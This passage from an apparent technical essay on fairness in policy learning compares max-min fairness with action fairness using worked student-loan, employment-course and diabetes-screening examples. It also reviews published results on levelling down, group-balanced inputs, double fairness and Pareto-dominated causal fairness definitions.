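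Max-min fairness and action fairness are rather awkward to combine because they tend to be useful in different situations. Bearth and colleagues consider action fairness particularly relevant when the action's effect has the same sign in every group, even if its size differs. That makes sense, because an equal chance of receiving an action is worth having if the action is good for you. But if the effects always have the same sign, max-min fairness makes no difference to the choice among blind rules. It matters mainly when the signs differ, so that equal treatment means giving some people an action that harms them or withholding it from others whom it would help. A lender legally forbidden to use gender can still use the max-min criterion to choose among the lawful rules. If the decision-maker is free to drop the restriction, the clash is a reason to consider doing so.

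### Why opposite signs are not enough

Even when the groups want different things, max-min fairness and ordinary policy learning may select the same blind policy. In the employment office example, everyone with a long work history gets a place, and applicants with short histories get one with probability q. Women then average 10 − 2q months in work, and men average 12 + 4q.

If half the applicants are women, the policy value is 11 + q, so ordinary policy learning places everyone, while max-min fairness sets q = 0. But if three-quarters were women, the policy value would be 10.5 − 0.5q, and ordinary policy learning would also set q = 0.

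The aims can also agree on placing everyone on the course. Suppose men could expect 0 months in work without the course, instead of 9, and the treatment effects stayed the same. Men would then average 3 + 4q months, which is at most 7, and women would average at least 8. Men would have the lowest value under every policy, so maximising the lowest value means setting q = 1. With equal numbers of women and men, ordinary policy learning also sets q = 1.

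In both variations, no blind policy could do better for the group with the lowest value under the ordinary optimum, so the ordinary optimum is already max-min fair. Max-min fairness therefore changes the decision only if the ordinary optimum sacrifices a group that is already the worst off or becomes so as a result. Whether that happens depends on the groups' sizes and starting points as well as their treatment effects.

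### The adversary's weights

Ordinary policy learning maximises the average of the group values, weighted by each group's share of the population. A max-min policy also maximises a weighted average, but with different weights. They are the weights an adversary would choose to make the lender's average as low as possible, knowing that the lender will then pick the best policy for those weights.

In the loan example, let w be the weight on women. The average is

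w(1 − b) + (1 − w)(½ + b/2) = (1 + w)/2 + b(1 − 3w)/2.

If w is below 1/3, the lender sets b = 1 and gets 1 − w. If w is above 1/3, the lender sets b = 0 and gets (1 + w)/2. As w rises, 1 − w falls and (1 + w)/2 rises, so the adversary does best where the two are equal, at w = 1/3. The lender's average is then 2/3, the same as the lowest group value under the max-min policy.

The max-min policy maximises some weighted average of the group values. Call the lowest group value under this policy v. A weighted average is never below the lowest value, so the max-min policy gives the lender an average of at least v, whatever the weights. A minimax theorem guarantees that, for some weights, no policy gives an average above v. (Wang and colleagues use a version by Ky Fan for their classifiers.) With those weights, the max-min policy therefore maximises the average, and every group with a positive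 weight has a value of exactly v under it, since otherwise the average would exceed v. In the original employment office, men average 12 months under the max-min policy and women 10, so the adversary puts all the weight on women.

The converse does not hold. With a weight of 1/3 on women, the term with b disappears, so the weighted average is 2/3 for every b, including b = 0 and b = 1. Maximising the weighted average narrows down the candidates, but the lender still has to find one under which neither group falls below 2/3.

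The adversary's weight of 1/3 is also the share of women at which the ordinary optimum switched from lending to not lending. At that share, ordinary policy learning weights the groups as the adversary does, so the max-min policy is one of its optimal policies. The further the actual shares are from the adversary's weights, the more the optimal policies under the two aims can differ.

Viviano and Bradic use weighted averages more generally. They choose among the policies that maximise some weighted average of the groups' welfare, which are the policies under which neither group can gain without a loss to the other. *Minimax Demographic Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2022) gives the adversarial form for prediction models, where it leads to algorithms that alternate between adjusting the weights and refitting the model.

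All of this assumes that a mixture of two permitted policies, such as a lottery between them, is itself permitted. Bian and colleagues criticise the weighted-average method for missing some policies when this condition fails. Suppose the lender refuses to use lotteries and has only three rules. Lending to nobody gives women 1 and men 0.5, lending to everyone with high grades gives women 0 and men 1, and a third rule based on the applicant's subject gives both 0.6. The third rule is max-min fair. But whatever the weights, one of the other two rules has a weighted average of at least 2/3, so maximising a weighted average never selects the third.

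Blindness and equal rates both allow mixtures of policies, but the stricter form of independence may not. In the earlier example, applicants' age and work history together reveal their gender. Placing everyone under 40 is independent of gender, as is placing everyone with a long history. If the office tosses a coin to decide which rule to apply to each applicant, women under 40 are certain of a place because they qualify under both rules, and older women have no chance. Every man qualifies under exactly one rule and has a chance of one half. Men and women are still placed at equal rates, but the distribution of chances differs by gender, so the mixture breaks the stricter requirement. Fixing a set of transformed covariates that are jointly independent of S, and permitting every policy based on them, avoids this problem.

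### When the covariates reveal the group

Blindness has no effect if X determines the group. Each covariate value then occurs in only one group, so the effects at a given value can't have opposite signs in the two groups, and the lender can still apply π*.

Independence can still set the groups against each other, because it requires the same treatment rate in both. Suppose the action raises the outcome of every member of group A from 0 to 1 and lowers the outcome of every member of group B from 1 to 0. Group A's value is then the share of its members who receive the action, and group B's value is one minus its share. Treating all of A and none of B gives both groups a value of 1. But if both are treated at the same rate r, their values are r and 1 − r, and the lower value is at most ½, which it reaches when r = ½. Ordinary policy learning under the same restriction would treat everyone if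 A were the larger group and no one if B were, leaving the smaller group with 0.

Independence can also create a conflict when the covariates do not reveal the group and the effects have the same sign in both groups. Bearth and colleagues give the example of courses in the local language, which may keep native speakers out of work for longer. Suppose such a course adds one month in work for people who speak the language poorly and takes away one month for everyone else, whatever their citizenship. A blind policy that assigns the course only to people who speak the language poorly is then best for both citizens and foreigners. But if 10 per cent of citizens and 70 per cent of foreigners speak it poorly, this policy assigns the course to seven times as large a share of foreigners as of citizens, so it violates independence.

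Suppose language is the only covariate and the policy must satisfy both blindness and independence. Let u be the chance of a place for poor speakers and v the chance for everyone else. Equal rates require 0.1u + 0.9v = 0.7u + 0.3v, which holds only if u = v. The office must therefore give everyone the same chance and ignore language, even though it is the one fact that matters. If everyone is placed, citizens lose 0.8 months on average and foreigners gain 0.4 months, so the groups' interests now conflict, and the max-min policy depends on which group has the lower value to begin with.

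Leaving aside people whom the action neither helps nor harms, an action-fair policy can give every group its best value only if two conditions hold. The action must never help one group and harm another at the same covariate value, and the same proportion of each group must gain from it. The loan example meets neither condition, since half the men gain from a loan and none of the women do. The language course fails only the second. Bearth and colleagues conclude that equal shares are not a reasonable aim for such a course. They also mention a weaker requirement, under which recommendations must be independent of S only among people who are alike in the characteristics relevant to the decision. If language skill counts as relevant, the office can give places to everyone who speaks the language poorly and nobody else, and citizens and foreigners both reach their best value.

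## When does the max-min policy give both groups equal value?

With one rule for both genders, max-min fairness gave women and men the same value, two-thirds each, in the student-loan example. In the employment office, it gave women 10 months and men 12. Frauen and colleagues show in their second lemma that the two values must be equal if the policy gives the worse-off group less than the highest value it could achieve.

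### The second lemma

Take two groups, 0 and 1, and let π be max-min fair among the action-fair policies. Let t be the group with the lower value under π, or either group if they tie. Group t has an unused gain if some of its members have covariates x for which

τ(x,t) > 0 and π(x) < 1, or τ(x,t) < 0 and π(x) > 0.

These people would benefit from the action but are not certain to receive it, or would suffer from it but might receive it anyway. The lemma says:

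If group t has an unused gain, then V_0(π) = V_1(π).

Its second part concerns equal-value fairness with no permitted difference. Under the same condition, the best action-fair policy with equal group values is also max-min fair. When the groups have equal values, the policy value is that common value, whatever the groups' sizes. The max-min policy is one of these equal-value policies, and no other can have a higher common value, because its minimum would then be higher too.

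The lemma's contrapositive is perhaps more useful. If the max-min policy leaves the groups with different values, the worse-off group has no unused gain. The policy always gives the action to those in the group whom it helps and never to those whom it harms. No policy could do better for that group, even one that used S.

### Proof by a small change

Suppose that V_0(π) < V_1(π) and that group 0 has an unused gain on a set C of covariate values. Change the policy slightly on C, in the direction that helps group 0:

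π′(x) = π(x) + ε where τ(x,0) > 0, and π(x) − ε where τ(x,0) < 0.

Group 0's value rises by ε times the average size of its treatment effects on C, counting people outside C as zero. Group 1's value may fall, but the loss shrinks with ε. Since group 1's value was strictly higher to begin with, a small enough ε keeps it above group 0's old value. Both groups' values then exceed the old minimum, so π was not max-min fair.

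In the loan example, giving applicants with high grades a 0.5 chance of a loan yields a value of 0.5 for women and 0.75 for men. Cutting the chance to 0.4 raises the women's value to 0.6 and lowers the men's to 0.7. The lender can keep raising the lower value by cutting the chance further, until the two values are equal.

The proof requires that the policy can be changed in small steps. A lender who refuses to use lotteries must lend to all applicants with high grades or to none of them. The max-min policy is then to lend to none, which gives women an expected value of 1 and men 0.5, although men with high grades would still gain from a loan.

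Equality also requires that there be only two groups. Suppose we add a third group to the loan example, whose members have an expected value of 1 with or without a loan. The max-min policy stays the same and gives the three groups 2/3, 2/3 and 1. Women could still gain more, but only by pushing men below 2/3. Equality holds only among the groups to which the adversary from the previous section gives positive weight, and the third group's weight is zero.

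A more serious gap in the proof is that Frauen and colleagues do not check that the changed policy π′ is also action fair, as it must be. π′ still satisfies blindness because it depends only on x, but it may not satisfy independence, because the covariate values in C may be more common in one group than in the other.

The language course shows that the lemma can fail under action fairness, which in this example means giving everyone the same chance u of a place. A place reduces citizens' time in work by an average of 0.8 months and increases foreigners' by 0.4. If citizens expect 12 months in work without the course and foreigners 9, the averages are 12 − 0.8u for citizens and 9 + 0.4u for foreigners. The max-min policy therefore sends everyone on the course, for values of 11.2 and 9.4. Foreigners who speak the language well would do better without the course, so they have an unused gain.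 But excusing the good speakers would violate independence, because it would excuse 90 per cent of citizens and 30 per cent of foreigners. The values therefore stay unequal even though the lemma's condition holds.

The lemma is therefore correct for blindness alone. It is also correct for full action fairness if the covariates are independent of S, as grades are in the loan example, or if the office first transforms them to be independent of S. If the office transforms them, τ has to be the average effect given the transformed covariates.

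### When the action helps everyone

Frauen and colleagues give an example in which the lemma's condition fails. They keep the student-loan population but change the outcomes so that everyone gains from a loan.

| Applicants | Expected outcome with a loan | Expected outcome without | Treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, low grades | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Women, high grades | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Men, low grades | 1 | 0 | 1 |
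| Men, high grades | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Let a be the chance of a loan with low grades and b the chance with high grades. The published calculation again leaves out the weights of one half. With them, the group values under a blind policy are

women: (a + b)/2 − 1

men: a/2 + b

Both groups' expected values rise with a and with b, so lending to everyone is best for women and for men. This policy gives women 0 and men 1.5. It is max-min fair and also maximises overall expected value. The two values are unequal because no other policy would give women more than 0.

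The gap between the groups is 1 + b/2, so no blind policy can bring it below 1. Equal-value fairness with a permitted difference of 1 would require refusing every applicant with high grades. Even if everyone with low grades still gets a loan, women's expected value then falls from 0 to −0.5 and men's from 1.5 to 0.5, and the policy value falls from 1.2 to 0.3.

A policy levels down when it makes groups more equal by making some people worse off and nobody better off. The philosopher Derek Parfit made levelling down a standard objection to valuing equality for its own sake. If the lender could use gender, it could close the gap completely by lending to all the women and none of the men. Both groups would then have a value of 0, so men would lose 1.5 and women would gain nothing. Under a single rule, women would lose too, because the lender can't withhold loans from men with high grades without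 withholding them from women with high grades.

Max-min fairness never requires levelling down. But because of the ties described earlier, it allows levelling down that reduces only the better-off group's value, as long as that group doesn't fall below the other. Leximin rules out this kind of levelling down too.

### Balanced and skewed inputs

*Algorithm Design* (Liang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general account from economics. It considers a designer who cares about two groups' average errors and the difference between them. An error can be any loss that depends on the decision and the person's type. If the type consists of a person's two potential outcomes and the loss is minus the outcome the person gets, a group's average error is minus its value, so the paper's results also apply to policies. The designer may randomise between permitted rules.

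The central distinction is between group-balanced and group-skewed inputs, and it depends only on the best permitted policy for each group. If several policies are equally good for a group, its best policy is the one among them that is best for the other group. The inputs are group-balanced if each group has a higher expected value than the other under its own best policy. They are group-skewed if one group has a higher expected value than the other under its own best policy and at least as high a value under the other group's best policy.

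| Example, with a blind rule | Women's best policy: women, men | Men's best policy: women, men | Inputs | Max-min policy: women, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student loans | 1, 0.5 | 0, 1 | Balanced | 0.67, 0.67 |
| Employment office | 10, 12 | 8, 16 | Skewed towards men | 10, 12 |
| Loans that help everyone | 0, 1.5 | 0, 1.5 | Skewed towards men | 0, 1.5 |

In the balanced case, the max-min policy gives both groups equal value. The policies under which neither group can gain without a loss to the other run from the women's best policy to the men's best. Women have the higher value at the first end and the lower value at the second, so the two values are equal at some policy in between. A policy with a higher minimum would be better for both groups than this one, which is impossible because neither group can gain without a loss to the other. The equal-value policy is therefore the max-min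 policy.

In the skewed case, suppose men have a higher expected value than women even under the women's best policy. Women then have the lower value, and by definition no permitted policy can raise it. The women's best policy is therefore max-min fair, and the men's interests matter only for breaking ties.

These are the lemma's two cases again, but this argument works for any class of policies that allows lotteries between its members. For example, it correctly handles the language course, where citizens are ahead whether everyone takes the course or nobody does. The inputs are therefore skewed, and the foreigners' best permitted policy is max-min fair. An office can also tell whether to expect equal values before it solves the max-min problem, by learning the best policy for each group and checking who is ahead under each.

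Which case applies depends on the groups' baseline outcomes as well as on treatment effects. Suppose every woman's expected outcome in the original loan example is lower by k, with or without a loan. If k is ¼, the inputs are still balanced, and the max-min policy lends to one in six applicants with high grades, which gives both groups 7/12. Once k exceeds ½, men are ahead even if nobody gets a loan, so the max-min policy is no longer a compromise between the groups. It lends to nobody, because that is best for women.

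Skewed inputs can also result from poor data. In an example from Liang and colleagues, a prediction works the same way in both groups but is noisier in one, perhaps because hospitals keep better records on high-income patients. If the loss is squared error, the inputs are then skewed towards the group with less noise.

### Which trade-offs remain

Liang and colleagues call a policy dominated if another policy is at least as good for each group, leaves a gap between them that is no larger, and is strictly better on at least one of these three measures. Their fairness-accuracy frontier consists of the outcomes of undominated policies. With balanced inputs, the frontier runs from one group's best outcome to the other's, and moving along it helps one group at the other's expense. With skewed inputs, it continues past the worse-off group's best outcome to outcomes that are worse for both groups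 but have a smaller gap between them.

Levelling down both groups is therefore defensible, if at all, only when the inputs are skewed. When they are balanced, some other policy is at least as equal and better for the groups. This limits the case for withholding useful information from an algorithm. Liang and colleagues mention clinicians who want to remove race from medical prediction tools while accepting that including it improves predictions for both groups. A concern for equal errors could justify removing race only if the inputs are skewed.

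Some people do prefer levelling down. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment from 2007 in which 31 per cent of subjects chose more equal payoffs over payoffs that were better all round. How much someone must dislike inequality to do so can be worked out in the loan example. For any two group values,

2 × min(V_0, V_1) = V_0 + V_1 − |V_0 − V_1|.

Max-min fairness is equivalent to maximising the sum of the two group values minus the gap between them, with the gap given a weight of one. If the better-off group loses one unit, the sum and the gap both fall by one, so the score does not change. With a larger weight on the gap, the score rises when the better-off group loses value, even if nobody gains. In the example where loans help everyone, refusing the applicants with high grades lowers the groups' total value by 1.5 and narrows the gap by 0.5, so it raises the score only if the gap's weight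 is above three.

Liang and colleagues also describe the policies along the frontier when any rule based on X is allowed. The path starts at the men's best rule. Where the groups disagree, decisions switch to the women's preference one covariate value at a time, in order of how much women gain for each unit that men lose, until every disputed decision suits the women. With balanced inputs, the max-min policy lies on this path. Neighbouring rules differ at only one covariate value, so the policy needs a lottery at one value at most, which should reassure policymakers who dislike deciding by chance.

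When the inputs are skewed towards men, the path continues by reversing decisions that suit both groups, starting where men lose most relative to women. In the example, that means refusing applicants with high grades, which lowers men's value by 1 and women's by 0.5. Refusing those with low grades as well would lower each group's value by 0.5 and leave the gap unchanged, so the frontier stops before that.

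Liang and colleagues examined two healthcare datasets that fairness researchers often use. One has skewed inputs. In the other, each group's best algorithm gives both groups the same error, which is possible only if a single outcome is best for both. Neither dataset resembles the student loans, where max-min fairness reaches equality by compromising between opposed interests. Two datasets are too few to show how common the student-loan pattern is.

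### Hiding group identity from someone else

A decision-maker who chooses the policy can't lose by knowing S, because they can always ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore consider two parties. An agent, such as a bank or a hospital, chooses the algorithm and cares only about accuracy. A regulator also cares about the gap, but controls only the information the agent receives. The regulator can hide an input, make it coarser or add noise. Berkeley administrators did something like this in 1997, when they reported applicants' test scores to the law school's admissions committee only as intervals.

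In this setting, hiding group identity makes every regulator worse off if and only if the other inputs are group-balanced. These regulators include those who care about the overall average, the worse-off group or almost entirely about the gap between groups. The result compares a ban with information that the regulator has tailored, possibly differently for each group, so it does not show that giving a bank raw data on its applicants' gender is better than a ban.

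Whether using gender raises the lowest group value can depend on how balanced the inputs are. In the student-loan example they are balanced, and a lender who may use gender can raise the lowest value from 2/3 to 1. In the employment office they are skewed, and women reach their best value of 10 months whether or not the policy uses gender.

Liang and colleagues also show that if group identity is available, hiding any other input that matters for the decision makes every regulator worse off. If group identity is not available, some regulators may do best to hide another input completely. They apply this to American universities, which have not been allowed to consider race in admissions since the Supreme Court's ruling against Harvard. The ruling might give someone who wants more equal results a new reason to exclude test scores.

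### Equal outcomes for people with the same covariates

A policy can give women and men equal value as groups even if expected outcomes differ greatly between women and men with the same covariates. Bian and colleagues have the stricter aim of making these expected outcomes equal. They call a policy doubly fair if it achieves this and is also blind.

To find such a policy, fix a covariate value x. Let d₁ be the men's expected outcome minus the women's if both receive the action, and d₀ the same difference if neither does. If everyone with these covariates has a chance π(x) of the action, the difference in expected outcomes is π(x)d₁ + (1 − π(x))d₀. Setting it to zero gives

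π(x) = d₀/(d₀ − d₁).

This is a valid probability if d₀ and d₁ have opposite signs, or if exactly one of them is zero. If they have the same sign, no doubly fair policy exists. For student-loan applicants with high grades, d₁ = 2 and d₀ = −1, so the probability is 1/3.

Bian and colleagues conclude that a doubly fair policy is unique if it exists, because at each x there is one equation with one unknown. They overlook the case in which d₀ and d₁ are both zero. For example, student-loan applicants with low grades have the same expected outcomes whatever their gender, so any probability of granting a loan treats them equally. That example has infinitely many doubly fair policies, and the lender can choose the one with the highest policy value.

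If the policy may use gender, equal outcomes are easier to achieve. At each x, a group's expected outcome can be anything between its outcome with the action and its outcome without it. Equality is possible wherever the women's range overlaps the men's, and the conditions of Bian and colleagues amount to this overlap. In the example where loans help everyone, the ranges meet at a single point, where all women get loans and no men do.

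Equal outcomes at every x don't guarantee equal group values, since one group may have more members with unfavourable covariates. They also don't guarantee good outcomes. The method of Bian and colleagues first finds the policies that do best on the two kinds of fairness, then chooses the one with the highest policy value among them. If exactly one policy is doubly fair, the method chooses it regardless of its value. In the employment office example, this would mean closing the course, however many months of work were lost as a result.

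Exact double fairness is rare in real data, so Bian and colleagues measure how far a policy departs from it. They average the squared difference between women and men with the same covariates, once for actions and once for outcomes. They compare their method with the ordinary optimum and with methods that prioritise one kind of fairness.

| Data | Policy | Policy value | Difference in actions | Difference in outcomes |
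|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motor insurance | Ordinary optimum | −9.38 | 0.33 | 1.14 |
| Motor insurance | Double fairness method | −10.16 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Motor insurance | Equal actions first | −10.22 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Motor insurance | Equal outcomes first | −10.34 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Entrepreneurship training | Ordinary optimum | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.12 |
| Entrepreneurship training | Double fairness method | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
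| Entrepreneurship training | Equal actions first | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Entrepreneurship training | Equal outcomes first | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.02 |

The insurance data cover 18,276 Belgian drivers, 28 per cent of them women. The policy decides whether to class each driver as high-risk, and its value is the insurer's revenue. Fairness concerns the customer's benefit, which is minus that revenue. Treating women and men with the same covariates alike removed about two-thirds of the measured difference in outcomes. The double fairness method removed more than four-fifths, and its policy value was about 8 per cent worse than the optimum. But the dataset has no premiums, so Bian and colleagues generated them with a formula that adjusts for gender. They therefore introduced some of the inequality that the method removes.

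The training data cover 335 North American undergraduates who applied to an entrepreneurship programme, and the outcome is whether they went on to work in a start-up. At first the estimated optimal policy was to admit everyone, which treats women and men identically. Bian and colleagues then limited admissions to 179, the number admitted in the original data, and the optimal policy depended heavily on gender. If that policy used no lotteries, the 0.68 in the table means that about two-thirds of applicants would have received a different decision had their gender been different.

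The double fairness method seems to have done very well here, with much smaller differences and almost no loss of value, but the policy that puts equal actions first has even smaller differences of both kinds. By the definition that Bian and colleagues use, that should have ruled out the policy their method chose. The method probably chose it anyway because it allows some slack for estimation error. The formula they give for the insurance data would put this slack at about 0.26 for 335 people, more than enough to admit a less fair policy with a higher value.

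The table reports differences between women and men but not the level each group reached, so levelling down can't be ruled out. The estimated share of applicants who go on to work in a start-up falls from 23 per cent under the optimum to 15 per cent under the policy that puts equal actions first, so at least one gender must have done worse, and possibly both did.

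## Does requiring action fairness help the worst-off group?

Requiring action fairness removes policies from the permitted class and adds none. It therefore can't raise the best attainable minimum. If Π_af is the set of action-fair policies in Π,

max over π in Π_af of min_s V_s(π) ≤ max over π in Π of min_s V_s(π).

If Π contains every policy based on X and S, the unrestricted optimal policy π* gives each group its highest possible value, so no action-fair policy can be better for any group. In the student-loan example, π* gives women and men a value of 1 each, and the max-min policy under action fairness gives them 2/3 each.

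This is a problem for the claim that max-min fairness is useful only together with action fairness. In the loan example, the interests of women and men conflict only when action fairness is required. Max-min fairness then divides the resulting loss between them. A critic may well ask why anyone would impose a requirement that creates this conflict.

### What each half costs

In the loan example, where grades carry no information about gender, blindness does all the damage.

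Suppose the lender must satisfy independence but may use gender. A loan lowers value by 1 for a woman with low grades and by 2 for a woman with high grades, so the least harmful way to match the men's loan rate is to lend to women with low grades. If a share r of each gender gets loans, with r at most ½, the value is 1 − r for women and ½ + r for men. Both values are ¾ at r = ¼.

| Requirement | Max-min policy | Women's group value | Men's group value |
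|---|---|---|---|
| None | Lend to men with high grades | 1 | 1 |
| Independence only | A one in two chance for women with low grades and men with high grades | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Blindness, with or without independence | A one in three chance for everyone with high grades | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The policy in the middle row is better for both groups than the blind one, but it is hard to defend. It lends to women who can't gain from a loan, purely so that women get loans as often as men. In the language course, by contrast, only the independence requirement did harm.

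### Blind rules that aim at equal rates

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, studied methods that use the sensitive attribute during training to bring the groups' selection rates together, but produce a model that doesn't take that attribute as an input. The alternative is to use the attribute openly and set a separate cut-off for each group.

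Their main theorem supports separate cut-offs for each group. If the share of each group to be selected is fixed, the most accurate way to fill those places is to take the people in each group with the highest probability of a good outcome. A blind rule that selects the same shares either makes the same choices or is less accurate.

The same argument applies to policies, with treatment effects in place of probabilities. Given any action-fair policy, the decision-maker could treat the same share of each group but choose the members with the largest τ(x,s). The policy would still be action-fair, and each group would do at least as well as before.

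To show what can go wrong, Lipton and colleagues invented data on 2,000 job applicants. Past employers had looked only at work experience, which averaged 11 years for men and 5 for women. Women also had longer hair. A blind method trained to equalise hiring rates favoured long hair, since hair length was the only other clue to gender. It rejected several women with over 12 years' experience because their hair was short, and accepted long-haired men whose experience alone would not have qualified them.

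They found a milder version of this in records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. Women's and men's admission rates were almost equal, so they added bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The blind method raised the ratio of women's admission rate to men's from 71.4 to 77.6 per cent, but could not raise it further. It also turned 43 admissions into rejections, five of them for women whose other characteristics resembled the men's. At the same accuracy, separate cut-offs reached a ratio only slightly higher, 78.3 per cent, but they could bring it close to 100 per cent with a loss of less than 1 per cent in accuracy.

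The blind method raised the ratio on only three of five public datasets. This is partly because the method relies on an approximation, so the theorem is stronger evidence than the experiments. Also, accuracy here means agreement with recorded outcomes or decisions, which may differ from what is good for the applicants.

*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds a concern about incentives. A gender-blind admissions rule can equalise men's and women's admission rates by favouring subfields that more women have chosen in the past, such as human–computer interaction, over male-dominated ones such as machine learning. Although meant to help women, the rule then disadvantages those who apply to study machine learning and gives later applicants a reason to avoid the subject.

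### Policies that every stakeholder would reject

A more general version of the objection comes from Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*. They consider a college that has places for only some of its applicants and knows each applicant's race and test score. Its stakeholders all want more graduates and more students from an under-represented group, but they disagree about how to weigh the two. The utility of admitting an applicant is

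u = (probability of graduating if admitted) + λ × (1 if in the under-represented group, otherwise 0)

where each stakeholder has their own λ, which is zero or more. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if some other policy within the budget has a higher total utility for every stakeholder.

Everyone prefers to give each group's places to its members most likely to graduate, however many places the group gets. An undominated policy therefore has one cut-off per group. Several causal definitions of fairness impose more conditions than two cut-offs can generally satisfy. One of them, counterfactual equalised odds, requires equal admission rates across groups among applicants who would graduate if admitted, and also among those who would not. The first requirement and the number of places together determine both cut-offs, so the second requirement will be met only by coincidence.

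Nilforoshan and colleagues proved that, for almost every possible distribution of applicants, all policies satisfying this definition are strongly dominated. The same holds for two other families of definitions, one of which includes counterfactual fairness. Counterfactual fairness requires that an applicant have the same chance of admission as if they had belonged to the other group, as in the earlier example of Nancy's test score.

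In the college example, counterfactual fairness requires a lottery that admits every applicant with the same probability, provided that any applicant could have had any test score had they been of another race. The applicant with the highest chance of admission must have a chance equal to an average of the chances of applicants in the other group, taken over every score. None of those chances is higher, so they must all equal it. The same reasoning, applied to applicants in the other group, shows that everyone in the first applicant's group has this chance too.

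None of these definitions is the same as action fairness, and the theorem doesn't show that equal admission rates are bad in themselves. A college could rank each group separately and admit the same share of each. If the under-represented group would otherwise have the lower admission rate, this would mean fewer graduates but more diversity, and stakeholders with a high λ would approve. The stakeholders' utilities also differ from group values, because a change could bring more graduates and more diversity while lowering one group's average outcome. The theorem is therefore similar to the objection to action fairness but does not prove it.

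Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, answers other critics of counterfactual fairness, but makes two points that bear on the lottery result. First, the definition was meant for predictions. A college could make counterfactually fair predictions of applicants' grades, then allocate places by a separate rule that takes account of numbers and balance. Second, such definitions depend on assumptions that no experiment can check. If being of a different race would have changed every applicant's score by the same number of points, cut-offs that differ by that number would be counterfactually fair, and no lottery would be needed. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider such a uniform effect unlikely, which seems right but can't be tested with the data.

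Others have accepted the result and looked for better definitions of fairness. *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) proposes a measure that many undominated policies can satisfy. *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (2023) focuses instead on the decision-maker's aims, because a constraint can still allow unfair policies. For example, a college could satisfy independence by admitting the least qualified members of a disadvantaged group.

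### Diabetes screening

The 2023 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues) extends the criticism to non-causal definitions of fairness. It also distinguishes problems like college admissions, where people compete for places, from those like diabetes screening, where testing one person takes nothing from anyone else. Screening is much closer to the setting in which π* is best for every group.

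*Designing equitable algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) works through this case with survey data on 18,000 Americans. Testing a patient for diabetes is worth the cost and inconvenience if their risk is above about 1.5 per cent. At the same age and body mass index, Asian patients have a higher risk than white patients, so the test can benefit an Asian patient and leave a similar white patient worse off. The effects have opposite signs, as in the loan example.

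A model that ignores race and ethnicity estimates a slim 30-year-old Asian patient's risk of diabetes at 1.15 per cent, but about 2 per cent of such patients have the disease. Under this model, nearly 14 per cent of Asian patients would miss a test they could expect to benefit from, and about 9 per cent of white patients would have a test that was not worth it for them.

Requiring independence does harm here too. With race in the model, 93 per cent of Asian patients and 76 per cent of white patients are above the threshold. Screening the riskiest 85 per cent of each group would equalise the rates, but would mean testing white patients with a risk of 1 per cent and refusing Asian patients with a risk of 2 per cent.

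These shares are a poor measure of how much each patient loses. The decisions that change are mostly for people near the threshold, where testing is only slightly better or worse than not testing. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (2023) finds that including race makes predictions clearly more accurate but has limited net benefits. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) reports a similar result for 477,558 patients. Leaving ethnicity out of a diabetes model reduced the benefit to Asian patients by 32 points, on a scale where the model with ethnicity scored 9,435. Someone with a moral reason to leave ethnicity out might willingly accept that loss.

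### When a restriction can help

The inequality at the start of this section compares the best attainable values. A group receives this value only if the decision-maker is trying to provide it and knows the treatment effects. If either condition fails, a restriction can make the worst-off group better off.

Suppose a bank cares only about profit. Its applicants with high grades are half men and half women, and all of them would benefit from a loan. The bank earns 3 on the average loan to a man in this group and loses 1 on the average loan to a woman. If it may use gender, it will lend only to the men. If it may not, it will lend to everyone in the group, because the average profit per loan is 1. Blindness to gender then helps the women but lowers the bank's profit. This is probably the best argument for blindness from the worst-off group's point of view, and it applies to many real lenders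 and employers. But Liang and colleagues' results suggest that a regulator may do better by tailoring the bank's information, if it can, than by banning the use of gender.

A decision-maker might also be hostile to a group. *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) describes a fear, rooted in American history, that doctors will misuse data on race, but argues that it would be a serious mistake to let this fear prevent accurate risk assessment. Ignoring race also gives little protection against hostility. The first version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) gives the example of redlining, in which a bank judges applicants by their neighbourhood and ignores their income and credit history. The bank then refuses loans to creditworthy applicants from poor areas without using race in its rule.

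Small samples are a different problem. Suppose the employment office has records of only 20 women with short work histories, ten of whom took the course, and that months in work have a standard deviation of 6 in each group of ten. The estimated effect then has a standard error of about 2.7 months. If the course actually added one month of work, the estimate would have the wrong sign more than a third of the time. If the effect were the same for men, adding the records of 200 men, half of whom took the course, would reduce that error rate to about one in nine. But if the course reduced women's time in work by four months and increased men's by one, the pooled estimate would usually recommend it to women as well. Lipton and colleagues acknowledge that unrepresentative data can make the gains from separate cut-offs hard to achieve. This is a reason to pool data carefully, which an office can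 do without a ban on using gender.

### Effects that reflect past discrimination

The policy π* takes treatment effects as given, whatever their cause. If employers refuse to hire women who have taken a technical course, the course will do little for women, and π* will not assign them to it. In *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control*, Plecko and Bareinboim (2023) argue that maximising expected benefit therefore does not guarantee fairness.

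In an example invented by Plecko and Bareinboim, a hospital can operate on half of its cancer patients. The benefit of surgery depends only on how severe the illness is, and the men tend to be more severely ill. Operating where the benefit is greatest means treating 75 per cent of the men and 25 per cent of the women. This rule treats patients with the same expected benefit alike. Plecko and Bareinboim regard that as a minimum requirement, and then ask why the benefit differs between the sexes. If part of the difference comes from a cause that the hospital considers discriminatory, their method removes that part before allocating operations.

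Silva describes a business owner who is more likely to fail because local customers are prejudiced against the owner's ethnic background. The risk is real, so a bank that refuses the loan can say it is protecting the applicant from debt. Silva objects that this assumes the applicant must bear the cost of failure. Public funds or tax incentives for banks could cover part of it.

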